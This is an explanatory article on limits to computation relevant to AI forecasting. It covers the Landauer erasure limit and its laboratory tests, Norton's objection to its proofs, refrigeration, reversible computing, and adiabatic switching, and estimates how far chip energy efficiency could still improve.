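# Long-range limits on computation and why forecasters disagree about them

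## What a limit on computation limits

A limit on computation is a bound on how much calculating a machine can do with a given amount of time, energy, matter or money. Physicists derive such bounds from thermodynamics and quantum mechanics, and engineers derive them from the behaviour of transistors and wires. Forecasters draw on both to set a ceiling, the highest value that computing power, efficiency or hardware per dollar can reach in their models. The ceiling determines whether a given computation, such as training a very large AI system, ever becomes affordable, and how far growth can go afterwards. This is why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses limits on scaling to estimate how much AI research effort could grow over a decade.

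Published estimates of the limits on computation can differ enormously and still both be right, because they measure different things. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that the energy efficiency of silicon chips can still improve roughly 200-fold. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. That is more than 35 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the 10^15 or so that a leading AI chip of 2023 performs. The two estimates count different kinds of operations, the first per unit of energy and the second per kilogram of matter each second, and only the first assumes silicon.

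### Bits, logical operations and FLOP

A bit is either 0 or 1. A logical operation turns input bits into output bits by a fixed rule. Lloyd uses three: AND returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, NOT flips a bit, and FANOUT copies one bit into two. Enough of these operations, wired together, can compute any function from bits to bits.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. Each number takes several bits, so one FLOP involves many logical operations, the number depending on the precision and the circuit. Ho and colleagues start from a design for multiplying two 4-bit whole numbers, with 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits. They count 368 transistors in these parts and reduce the total to 300, because a circuit designed as a whole can save a few. The transistor count grows roughly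 with the square of the number of digits, as the work does in long multiplication by hand, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. They compare this with the Nvidia H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Some of those serve other number formats, but even if only a third of the chip does 16-bit work, it still uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as the multiplier needs.

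There is therefore no single conversion rate between operations and FLOP. This hardly matters when the gap is 35 orders of magnitude, but it matters a great deal when the margin is 200-fold. Ho and colleagues put the ceiling at 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision, while the H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10^12 at 16-bit precision. That leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement after correcting for the sixteenfold difference in work per operation, compared with 3,400-fold without the correction.

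### Five quantities that people call computing power

At least five different quantities go by the name of computing power, and each matters in a different everyday situation.

- Operations per second determine whether a video game keeps up with the player. A frame that arrives a minute late is worthless, however little it cost.
- Operations per joule determine how long a phone runs on one charge, and how warm it gets. (A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second.)
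- Bits stored determine how many photographs fit on the phone. Frank, in *Physical Limits of Computing*, works out that a sugar cube holding one bit in every atom-sized volume would store about 10^24 bits, or 100 billion terabytes.
- Operations per dollar determine what a small firm gets for a month's rent of a server.
- Total operations ever performed are like the reading on a car's odometer, where operations per second are like its speed. A home computer can render an animated film over several weeks and do as many operations as a studio's machines do in an afternoon.

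The H100 shows how four of these quantities are related. It performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second and draws 700 watts, which gives the 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. Running continuously at full speed for five years, which Ho and colleagues take as a chip's useful life, it would perform about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. In 2023 the chip cost about $30,000 and five years of electricity about $3,000, so a dollar bought roughly 5 × 10^18 operations. If the price of the chip halves, operations per dollar nearly double and operations per joule stay the same. Buying a second chip doubles the rate and the total but doesn't change operations per joule or per dollar.

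The difference between a rate and a total matters in practice. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers two ways for a government to restrict AI research, a cap on total FLOP and a cap on the FLOP/s of the hardware that a developer may own. A hardware cap limits the rate but not the total, because researchers can run their machines for longer. At the largest scale, Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates a total, the number of elementary operations that all the matter in the universe could have performed since it began.

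The 200-fold and 10^50 figures don't conflict, because they limit different quantities. Lloyd bounds operations per second, and the energy in his calculation is all the energy the machine contains, including its mass. Ho and colleagues bound operations per joule of heat the machine gives off, and that energy has to be continually replaced and paid for.

### Physical, technology and economic limits

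A physical limit follows from the laws of physics and applies to any computer, whatever it is made of. A technology limit applies to one known way of building computers, such as with silicon transistors. Computing reaches an economic limit when the next improvement costs more than anyone will pay, or requires factories and power stations faster than builders can complete them.

Physical, technological and economic limits on computation can be very far apart. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, cites two sets of physical bounds, one that would allow another 150 years of Moore's law and one that would allow another 600. The semiconductor industry's roadmap at the time projected another 10 to 20 years, for technological and economic reasons.

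Forecasters can also easily put a limit in the wrong class. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and under a law of optics called the Abbe diffraction limit, the smallest spot a lens can focus depends on the light's wavelength. For 193-nanometre lasers, the spot is about 69 nanometres, which seemed to rule out transistors with smaller features. Yet manufacturers used the same lasers for the 45-nanometre generation of chips and, later, the 14-nanometre one, by distorting the stencil so that its blurred image came out in the intended shape. The law of optics still held, but inferring the smallest transistor from the smallest spot of light had assumed a particular way of printing. Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Markov recalls that 10 GHz processors were once on the roadmap for the 45-nanometre generation, but the industry got 3 to 4 GHz.

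Economic limits often follow from other kinds of limit. If the price of electricity stays flat, a ceiling on operations per joule is also a ceiling on operations per dollar. At the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues assume, a dollar buys 36 million joules. Even if H100s were free, a dollar would buy only about 5 × 10^19 operations, roughly ten times what it bought in 2023. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that power, cooling, networking and data centres can grow only as fast as construction allows, which may hold AI back well before any fundamental limit does.

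A physical upper bound rules out every machine above it but gives no evidence that anyone can build a machine near it. Lloyd himself warns that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained". Frank gives an example from storage. By one physical bound, a cubic metre containing a tonne of light could hold up to 60,000 bits in each cubic ångström, about the volume of a hydrogen atom, but the light would have a temperature of nearly a billion degrees. Frank would be surprised to see stable, readable storage exceed about ten bits per cubic ångström within a century. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes the thermodynamic limits on energy efficiency as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

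A forecaster who uses a physical bound as the ceiling assumes that engineers will reach it. Using a technology's limit instead assumes that nobody will replace the technology, and physics alone supports neither assumption.

### Energy, entropy and temperature

Most of the physical limits depend on three quantities. Energy is one of them because a system with more energy can change faster from one state to a distinguishably different one, and a computation is a sequence of such changes.

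In computing, entropy is the information about a system's state that nobody has. In Frank's example, three tiny magnets each point up or down. They have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, so they hold log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. If someone knows only which way one magnet points, one bit is known information and the other two are entropy. Measuring a magnet turns entropy into known information, and losing track of the magnet's direction turns that information back into entropy. The total of known information and entropy stays the same as long as the system's size and energy do. A system of limited size and energy has finitely many distinguishable states, so physics limits how much memory it can hold.

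Temperature is the energy a system must take in for each unit of entropy added, or T = ∂E/∂S at constant volume. Adding one bit of entropy doubles the number of possible states and takes 9.57 × 10^-24 joules for every kelvin of temperature (kelvins are degrees counted from absolute zero). Adding a bit of entropy to a warm room therefore takes more energy than adding one to a cold room. On this account, heat is energy whose state is entirely unknown.

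### Moore's law and the S-curve

Moore's law is an observed trend, not a limit. Lloyd calls it a law "of human ingenuity, not of nature". *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) noted that the cost per component falls as more components share a piece of silicon, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and was doubling roughly every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He extrapolated from five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry then adopted it as a target, which helped to make it come true.

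People now use "Moore's law" loosely for the doubling of computing power per dollar, and sometimes for progress in computing generally. But different measures of computing improve at different rates. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, without end. An S-curve starts in the same way, then slows and flattens towards a ceiling. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, has two parameters, which *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes as a growth rate r and a capacity K. Its equation is

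dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and N grows almost exponentially. The curve is steepest at N = K/2, when only one doubling remains. The three quantities below all start at 1 with the same growth rate.

| Exponential, no ceiling | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 999 |
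| 10,000 | 909 | 9,901 |

After a tenfold rise, the two logistic curves differ by less than one per cent, although their ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. Real measurements are rarely precise enough to tell them apart. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, makes the same point about technological forecasting in general. It also describes The Uncertain Future, a web tool that turns a user's probability estimates into a forecast of AI.

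Fitting software does not solve the problem. *Forecasting* (2020) reports that some researchers trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint. It also says that fitted S-curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and advises preferring the fit with the highest ceiling. A forecaster who is sure that the steepest point has passed must still choose a type of curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) lists variants, such as the Gompertz curve, whose steepest point typically comes before the curve is halfway to its ceiling.

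A ceiling fitted to past data can soon prove too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with 50% success, and it had described the growth of that figure as exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the same data and found that it was steepest on 6 June 2025. They offered this as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and said that data alone could not rule out either curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it is steepest. GPT-5 came out after that point, in August 2025, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 214 minutes, so the ceiling would be about seven hours at most. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview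 at 16 hours or more, over twice that ceiling. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks since the data that Ge and colleagues used.

In the same paper, Ge and colleagues model progress as a product of several S-curves, one for each underlying technology, and prove that such a product keeps growing until the last curve bends. A long record of exponential growth may therefore come from a series of technologies, each replaced by a successor as it reached its limit. Frank traces the growth of computing back this way, through transistors and vacuum tubes to relays and gears. If this picture is right, the record shows that successors have arrived so far, but the next one has yet to arrive. For transistors, Frank extended the industry's 1999 roadmap and expected wires on chips to approach the width of an atom between about 2040 and 2050, unless the trend levelled off first.

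## The energy cost of erasing information

Landauer's principle, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, holds that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. This minimum, the Landauer limit, is the same for every kind of memory and would apply to any technology that replaces the transistor, so forecasters often use it to set a ceiling on operations per joule.

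### Deriving the limit for one bit

Suppose that a memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and that a computer resets it to 0 either way. Before the reset the memory has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Afterwards it has one possible state and no entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy doesn't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, and therefore

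Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvins, a warm room, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Bennett (2011) explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that Landauer started from the laws of motion, which never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state. A memory can therefore lose the difference between 0 and 1 only if that difference passes to something else, such as the motion of nearby atoms. It usually leaves as heat, though Bennett notes that it could also disorder the surroundings in some other way.

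The limit covers more than resets. If an AND gate returns 0, its inputs could have been any of three pairs, so the gate has lost information. Physicists call such an operation logically irreversible. NOT loses nothing, because its output always reveals its input, and the limit sets no minimum for it. (Reversible computing tries to build whole programs out of steps like this.)

The bits inside a computer are seldom random. They follow from the program's input, so someone who knew the input could work them out, and for that person they would have no entropy to remove. Bennett argues that resetting each one still takes kT ln 2 of energy, because the hardware doesn't use that knowledge. He compares this to letting a gas expand freely into twice its volume and then doing work to compress it again.

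### Laboratory tests

Nobody tested Landauer's principle for fifty years. Experimenters could test it once theorists had shown how to calculate the heat from a particle's path and the forces on it, without measuring the heat directly.

The first test appeared in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in detail. The memory was a silica bead two micrometres wide, in water. A laser beam jumped between two spots ten thousand times a second, creating two wells about a micrometre apart, and the bit was 0 or 1 depending on which well held the bead. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the whole cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the 0 well, stopped the cell, and raised the barrier again.

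The researchers repeated each version of this procedure a few hundred times. The average heat fell as the push became slower, and the fitted curve levelled off at 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. The limit applies only to the average. In some runs the bead released less heat than the limit, or even absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules happened to push it the right way.

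In at least 5% of runs, the bead finished in the wrong well, and the limit for such incomplete erasure is lower. The team therefore averaged the heat only over runs in which the push left the bead in the right well. The 2025 review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* attributes the incomplete erasure to a lack of full control over the shape of the wells.

In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) steered a 200-nanometre fluorescent particle with electric forces, which a computer recalculated from a camera image every 10 milliseconds. This let them choose the shape of the wells and use a 13 kT barrier, and the erasure was complete. They found that infinitely slow erasure would take 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier without tilting the wells, so the particle ended up on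 either side at random and the procedure erased nothing. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, compared with a prediction of zero. The control is the more informative result because it shows that the work is needed to erase the information, not to manipulate the particle.

These figures include only the energy exchanged with the particle. The 5-milliwatt laser that lit the particle emitted more than 10^19 times the Landauer limit during one 15-second cycle.

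Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) report in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* that experimenters have since approached the limit with nanomagnets, electrical circuits, superconducting devices and single atoms. Their own memory is a tiny vibrating cantilever, which comes within 1% of the limit when they erase it slowly. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) tested a more general relation between entropy and energy in clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms. Their measurements agreed with theory, but they did not erase a bit, so the result is only weak evidence for the figure of kT ln 2 in particular.

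A few experiments have measured less than 0.69 kT per erased bit, and in each case something else accounts for the difference. For example, if one well is wider than the other, a particle reset into the wider well has more room to move, and this gain in entropy offsets part of the entropy lost by erasing the bit. A 2025 experiment with a levitated particle started with the memory out of equilibrium, which amounts to storing usable energy in it beforehand.

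In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a bit using an average of 0.54 kT of work, 22% below the limit. They too used a cantilever, with a feedback circuit that creates the two wells by switching a voltage whenever the tip crosses the midpoint. They delayed the switch until the tip was slightly past the midpoint. Each late switch drew a little energy out of the cantilever, which made it behave as if it were colder than the room. But to switch late, the circuit must store which side the tip came from, and the measured work doesn't include erasing that memory. With a very long delay, the measured work would fall to zero and erasing the memory would take exactly kT ln 2. Dago and Bellon conclude that the limit still holds.

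### Why fast erasure costs more

Erasing information near the limit is slow by computing standards. The pushes in the 2012 experiment lasted between 5 and 40 seconds, and reaching the limit exactly would take an infinite amount of time.

Friction explains most of the extra cost. Dragging a bead through water takes a force proportional to its speed, so covering the same distance in half the time takes twice the work. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, turned this into bounds on W, the least average work that any procedure can achieve in a time τ:

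ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/(Dτ).

Var(x) measures how widely the particle's position varies before the erasure, and D measures how quickly it diffuses. The bounds on the extra work for slow and very fast erasure differ by a factor of four because the work grows with the square of the distance the particle travels. A slow procedure carries the particle all the way into the other well, but a very fast one can leave it just past the midpoint, about half as far. Proesmans and colleagues also compared three sets of earlier measurements with their optimum and found that the extra work had been three to six times higher than necessary.

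The extra energy needed to erase a bit in a limited time varies widely between devices. For the bead in water, Bérut and colleagues fitted it as 8.15 kT divided by the time in seconds, or about 0.8 kT for a ten-second push. For the cantilever, which swings about 1,090 times a second and meets much less friction, Barros and colleagues fitted about 0.004 kT divided by the time in seconds, roughly two thousand times less.

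When an erasure takes less than about two milliseconds, the cantilever has no time to pass its heat to the air. Squeezing two states into one therefore warms it, which raises the minimum work from 0.69 kT to 1 kT, plus a term that grows as the erasure gets shorter. Barros and colleagues used machine learning to search for better procedures, and for erasures lasting about a millisecond they found one that needed a quarter of the work of the simple method.

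None of these fits gives the energy needed to erase a bit on a chip in a nanosecond. *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022) predicts that practical computers will use far more energy than the limit, because they have to erase bits quickly. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, analysed a bit stored as the presence or absence of a single particle, such as an electron. Their results suggest that the shortest timescale for erasure is ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At 300 kelvins this is about 2.5 × 10^-14 seconds, and one cycle of a 3 GHz chip lasts about 13,000 times longer. Physics may therefore allow erasure that uses little energy and is fast enough for computing, but this result comes from an idealised model.

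### From erasures to FLOP per joule

To get a ceiling on FLOP per joule, a forecaster must also decide how many bits each FLOP erases. The research organisation Forethought estimates this in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases at least 8 bits, and Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to 10. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by 10 gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips manage about 10^13, which leaves room for roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

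Forethought calls this a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It rounds the figure down to about 6 orders of magnitude in its summary. It expects only about 2 orders of magnitude of improvement from current chipmaking methods, so most of the gain would have to come from technology that does not exist yet.

The starting figure of 10^13 operations per joule looks slightly high. The H100 performs about 3 × 10^12 operations per joule at 8-bit precision, twice its 16-bit rate. If efficiency has kept doubling every 2.7 years, a leading chip of 2026 would reach about 6 × 10^12. The error hardly matters, since halving the starting figure adds only 0.3 orders of magnitude to the gap.

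The number of erasures per FLOP matters more. The table shows the gap in orders of magnitude, at 300 kelvins.

| Erasures per FLOP | Ceiling, FLOP per joule | Gap from 10^13 | Gap from the H100 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 × 10^19 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

Forethought's method gives about five erasures for multiplying 4-bit numbers. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier of the kind Ho and colleagues describe would have 64 AND gates and 56 adding circuits. An AND gate turns two bits into one, and a typical adding circuit turns three into two. If each of these 120 parts discards its inputs, one multiplication erases something like 100 bits. Reducing that to 10 would require running most of the circuit without erasing anything, so Forethought's ceiling for irreversible computing assumes a good deal of reversible computing.

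On an H100, each 16-bit operation takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules and occupies about 148,000 transistors for one clock cycle. That is 5 × 10^-18 joules per transistor, or about 1,700 times the Landauer limit. (Jun and colleagues gave a similar figure in 2014, when the most efficient switches used about 1,000 kT.) If every transistor used only the Landauer limit in each cycle, the chip would be 3.2 orders of magnitude more efficient. The other four or so orders of magnitude in the gap between the chip and the limit would have to come from doing the same arithmetic with about 20 erasures instead of 148,000 working transistors. More than half of the possible improvement therefore depends on how far engineers can simplify the circuits, which cannot be determined from Landauer's principle.

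### Temperature and refrigeration

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can in principle erase bits while releasing less heat. At 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the limit is 7.4 × 10^-22 joules per bit, about a quarter of its value at room temperature (300 kelvins). At 4 kelvins, it is 75 times lower than at room temperature.

Refrigeration cancels the saving. Moving heat Q from a chip at temperature T₁ to surroundings at a higher temperature T₂ takes work of at least Q(T₂/T₁ − 1), by the second law. The total energy per bit is the heat plus this work:

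kT₁ ln 2 × (T₂/T₁) = kT₂ ln 2.

The minimum total energy needed to erase a bit, including refrigeration, depends only on the temperature of the surroundings. For a chip at 77 kelvins in a 300-kelvin room, the refrigerator needs at least 2.1 × 10^-21 joules for each bit, which brings the total to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, the same as for a chip at room temperature. Real refrigerators are less efficient, so the total would be higher. Cooling may still help a real chip that runs far above the limit, for example by making its wires conduct better.

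Running a computer at a lower temperature reduces the total energy needed to erase information only if its surroundings are already cold. A computer in deep space that could radiate its heat at 2.7 kelvins would have a minimum energy per erased bit about 110 times lower than one in a warm room. Some forecasters have considered waiting to compute until the universe is colder still.

### Do the proofs assume the second law?

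The derivation above took the second law as a premise. In *Waiting for Landauer*, Norton (2011) argues that Landauer's principle has never had a sound proof, and he objects in part that people also use the principle to defend the second law. The usual example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so extracts useful work from heat without expending any. The standard answer is that the demon must eventually erase its records of the molecules, which takes at least as much work as the demon gained.

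Norton and John Earman put the objection as a dilemma. If we assume that the demon and the gas together behave as an ordinary thermal system, we have already assumed the second law, and the energy needed for erasure is whatever keeps that law true. If we don't assume this, someone has to supply a new physical principle and justify it independently.

Norton also rejects proofs based on the erasure process itself. A common model of a bit is a single molecule in a box with a partition down the middle, where left means 0 and right means 1. In one proof, erasure compresses the molecule from the whole box into half of it. Norton replies that the molecule was always in one half, so erasure only has to move it. Another proof removes the partition, lets the molecule move throughout the box, and compresses it back into the left half. This does require kT ln 2 of energy, but Norton attributes that to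 the wasteful first step and sees no reason why every method must include it.

In 2007, James Ladyman and colleagues instead coupled an erasure to a process that lowers entropy and used a statistical form of the second law to show that the erasure must create at least as much entropy as the process removes. Norton answers that the idealised steps they allow, such as measuring a molecule's position without creating entropy, can combine into a machine that breaks the second law, so their assumptions contradict each other. He adds that random thermal motion would ruin such steps at molecular scale, and that overcoming it would create entropy.

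The principle's defenders largely concede the point about the second law. Short, Ladyman and colleagues (2005) openly assume the law in their defence. Bennett considers the dilemma the best of the objections and accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thinks it still helps explain why the demon fails. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) goes further, holding that the principle follows rigorously from statistical physics, which has been successful for a century and a half. In *Landauer Defended* (2013), Ladyman and Robertson, two of the Bristol philosophers, defend the 2007 proof against the charge of inconsistency.

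Bennett also answers the argument that erasure need only move the molecule. A machine that moves it from right to left, but leaves it alone if it is already on the left, must follow a different set of steps in each case. Both sets must lead back to the same starting point, or the machine couldn't repeat the job. Once they have merged, nothing in the machine records which set it followed, so the merger is itself an erasure and requires kT ln 2 of energy. The dispute is largely about whether a machine can treat the two cases differently and then keep no record of which one occurred, without using any energy.

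The bead, the feedback-trap particle and the cantilever each lost their bit when the experimenters lowered the barrier between the two wells, which is much like removing the partition. The experiments therefore show that erasing a bit this way requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, but they don't show that every other method must.

But the objection gives forecasters little reason to expect erasure to use less energy than the limit. If Ladyman and colleagues are right, a machine that reliably erased information with less energy, even when all its effects were counted, could power an engine that ran on the heat of the room. Anyone who thinks such an engine is impossible should accept the limit, whether or not it has an independent proof. Norton's argument about thermal motion even suggests that computing with single molecules would use more energy than the limit, because each step would need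 extra energy to finish reliably.

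## Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing would have no minimum heat per operation. Forethought's ceiling on FLOP per joule covers only computers that erase, which makes it a technology limit, though one derived from a physical limit. Reversible computing is the attempt to exceed that ceiling by avoiding erasure.

IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if every output could have come from only one input. A reversible gate therefore needs as many outputs as inputs. An AND gate has two inputs and one output. If its inputs are random, they hold two bits of information and its output holds 0.81 bits on average, so the gate loses 1.19 bits.

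The Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits, a and b, through unchanged, and flips the third bit, c, only if a and b are both 1.

| a, b | AND output | Toffoli outputs if c = 0 | Toffoli outputs if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
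| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

All eight Toffoli outputs are different, so each one reveals its inputs. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits.

The Toffoli gate can also act as ordinary gates. If c is set to 0, the third output is a AND b. If a and b are both set to 1, the third output is NOT c. If b is set to 1 and c to 0, the third output is a copy of a, so the gate acts as FANOUT. Since AND, NOT and FANOUT together can compute any Boolean function, so can Toffoli gates.

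### Bennett's method

A Toffoli gate keeps its inputs, so a long program built from these gates accumulates intermediate results. Landauer considered reversible computing impractical because these results would quickly fill the memory (Fanatical Futurist, 2025). Erasing them would release the heat that the reversible gates had avoided.

Frank credits Charles Bennett with showing in 1973 that a computer can reuse its memory without erasing it. Bennett's machine first runs the program forwards and keeps a record of every step. It then copies the answer into blank memory. Finally, it runs the program backwards, undoing each step until the workspace is blank again and only the input and the copied answer remain.

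Suppose a machine has to compute a AND b AND c, using a scratch bit and an answer bit that both start at 0. One Toffoli gate puts a AND b into the scratch bit. A second puts the AND of the scratch bit and c into the answer bit. Repeating the first gate then returns the scratch bit to 0. This takes three gates instead of two, and the machine never erases anything.

Frank calls the last step "uncomputing". It works because the machine still has a and b, which determine what the scratch bit contains. Ordinary computers overwrite memory without using this kind of information, so they dissipate at least the Landauer minimum of energy as heat.

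Running the program backwards roughly doubles the number of steps. Memory use can increase much more, because the record grows with every step, however little memory the original program needed. A program that runs for a trillion steps needs room for about a trillion entries.

In 1989 Bennett published a way to use less memory by taking more time. The machine divides the program into segments and saves a snapshot at the end of each one. After two segments, it runs the first one backwards to clear the middle snapshot, so advancing two segments takes three runs. It can then treat each pair as one long segment and repeat the process. With 1,024 segments, this takes 3^10 = 59,049 runs, so the program takes about 58 times as long as with the 1973 method. But the machine stores at most 11 snapshots plus the record of one segment at any time.

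Some programs need much less than this. Much of the arithmetic in AI is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a machine multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of 8-bit whole numbers. It can multiply two entries into a scratch register, add the product to a running total, and then undo the multiplication to clear the register. The addition is reversible because subtracting the product would recover the old total. The machine does each multiplication twice, but no record builds up. It ends with a million totals of 32 bits each. Even if it later erases them all, it erases only 0.016 bits for each of the two billion useful operations, about 600 times fewer than the 10 that Forethought assumes. Floating-point numbers are more difficult because rounding discards digits.

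### Slow switching

Reversible logic saves energy only if the hardware can change its bits without losing much energy in other ways. On a chip, a wire and the transistors it controls act as a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. A charged wire might stand for 1 and an uncharged wire for 0.

An ordinary chip charges a wire by connecting it to a supply that is already at the full voltage, V. If the wire's capacitance is C, the supply delivers CV² of energy. Half of this is stored in the wire and the other half, ½CV², becomes heat, whatever the resistance. When the chip later discharges the wire, the stored half becomes heat too.

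In adiabatic switching, the supply voltage rises gradually instead. If it takes a time t, the current is CV/t. The heat released in a resistance R is the current squared, times the resistance, times the time:

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t)CV².

This holds when t is many times longer than RC, which is roughly the time the wire takes to charge when switched suddenly. Doubling t halves the loss, as it does for a bead dragged through water.

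The circuit must also discharge the wire gradually and return the energy to the supply. To avoid a sudden jump, it has to connect the wire to a supply at the same voltage, which depends on whether the wire holds 0 or 1. Reversible logic preserves the information needed to work out the bit. *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, a white paper from Vaire, a London company developing reversible chips, describes keeping inputs and outputs in place until the circuit has recovered the energy. A resonator, in which electrical energy swings back and forth like a pendulum, stores the energy for the next operation.

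For example, a wire might have a capacitance of one femtofarad (10^-15 farads), a resistance of 10,000 ohms and a supply of one volt. RC is then 0.01 nanoseconds and CV² is 10^-15 joules. Switching the wire suddenly loses 5 × 10^-16 joules. The table shows the loss with slower switching, and how many slower devices it takes to match the throughput of one that switches in 0.1 nanoseconds.

| Time per switch | Heat per switch | Devices needed | Total power |
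|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ns | 10^-16 J | 1 | 1 µW |
| 1 ns | 10^-17 J | 10 | 0.1 µW |
| 10 ns | 10^-18 J | 100 | 0.01 µW |
| 3,400 ns | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 34,000 | 0.00003 µW |

Switching a device ten times more slowly cuts the energy lost per switch to a tenth. Doing the same work at the same rate then takes ten times as many devices, but together they use a tenth of the power. In the last row, the loss per switch equals the Landauer limit at room temperature. Slower switching would lose even less, because the limit applies only to erasing information and this circuit erases none.

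Hannah Earley, who co-founded Vaire, calculated how heat relates to speed in reversible computers in general. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), AI is suited to using more processors at lower speeds because its computations already run on many processors in parallel.

### Does reversible computing remove the energy ceiling?

Some researchers think reversible computing could keep raising operations per joule indefinitely. In *Reversible Computing*, a talk at a US research laboratory, Frank (2021) called it "the only future for general digital computing". The argument has four premises: reversible logic can compute anything, engineers can make friction as small as they like, correcting errors takes little energy, and people can afford to use slower devices in larger numbers.

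Nobody disputes that reversible logic is universal, but the extra steps it needs use energy. If a program takes 58 times as many steps, the hardware must lose less than 1/58 as much energy per step to save any energy. A computer also needs blank memory for new data from the outside world. It can't uncompute a camera image, because it did not compute the image, so it must store the image forever or erase it. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, names perception and error correction as the two things that still limit reversible computers. Perception is a minor limit for a machine that does a lot of computing on little new data, as when it multiplies large matrices.

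The formula for slow switching puts no lower limit on friction, but it leaves out leakage. Transistors let a little current through even when they are off, so slower operations leak more energy. If the device in the table leaks one nanowatt, its total loss is lowest when each switch takes about 3.2 nanoseconds. That minimum is 6.3 × 10^-18 joules, about one-eightieth of the loss from sudden switching but still about 2,200 times the Landauer limit. Reducing the leakage a hundredfold lowers the minimum only tenfold. The resonator also loses some energy. Vaire told Maddyness, a start-up news site, that "we can never recover all the energy".

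Leakage is a property of transistors, so another technology might have much less of it. Frank cites the physicist Konstantin Likharev, who analyzed a superconducting device that could approach zero energy loss. This analysis shows that losses can fall below those of today's transistors, but it covers only one device, and a working computer would require much more.

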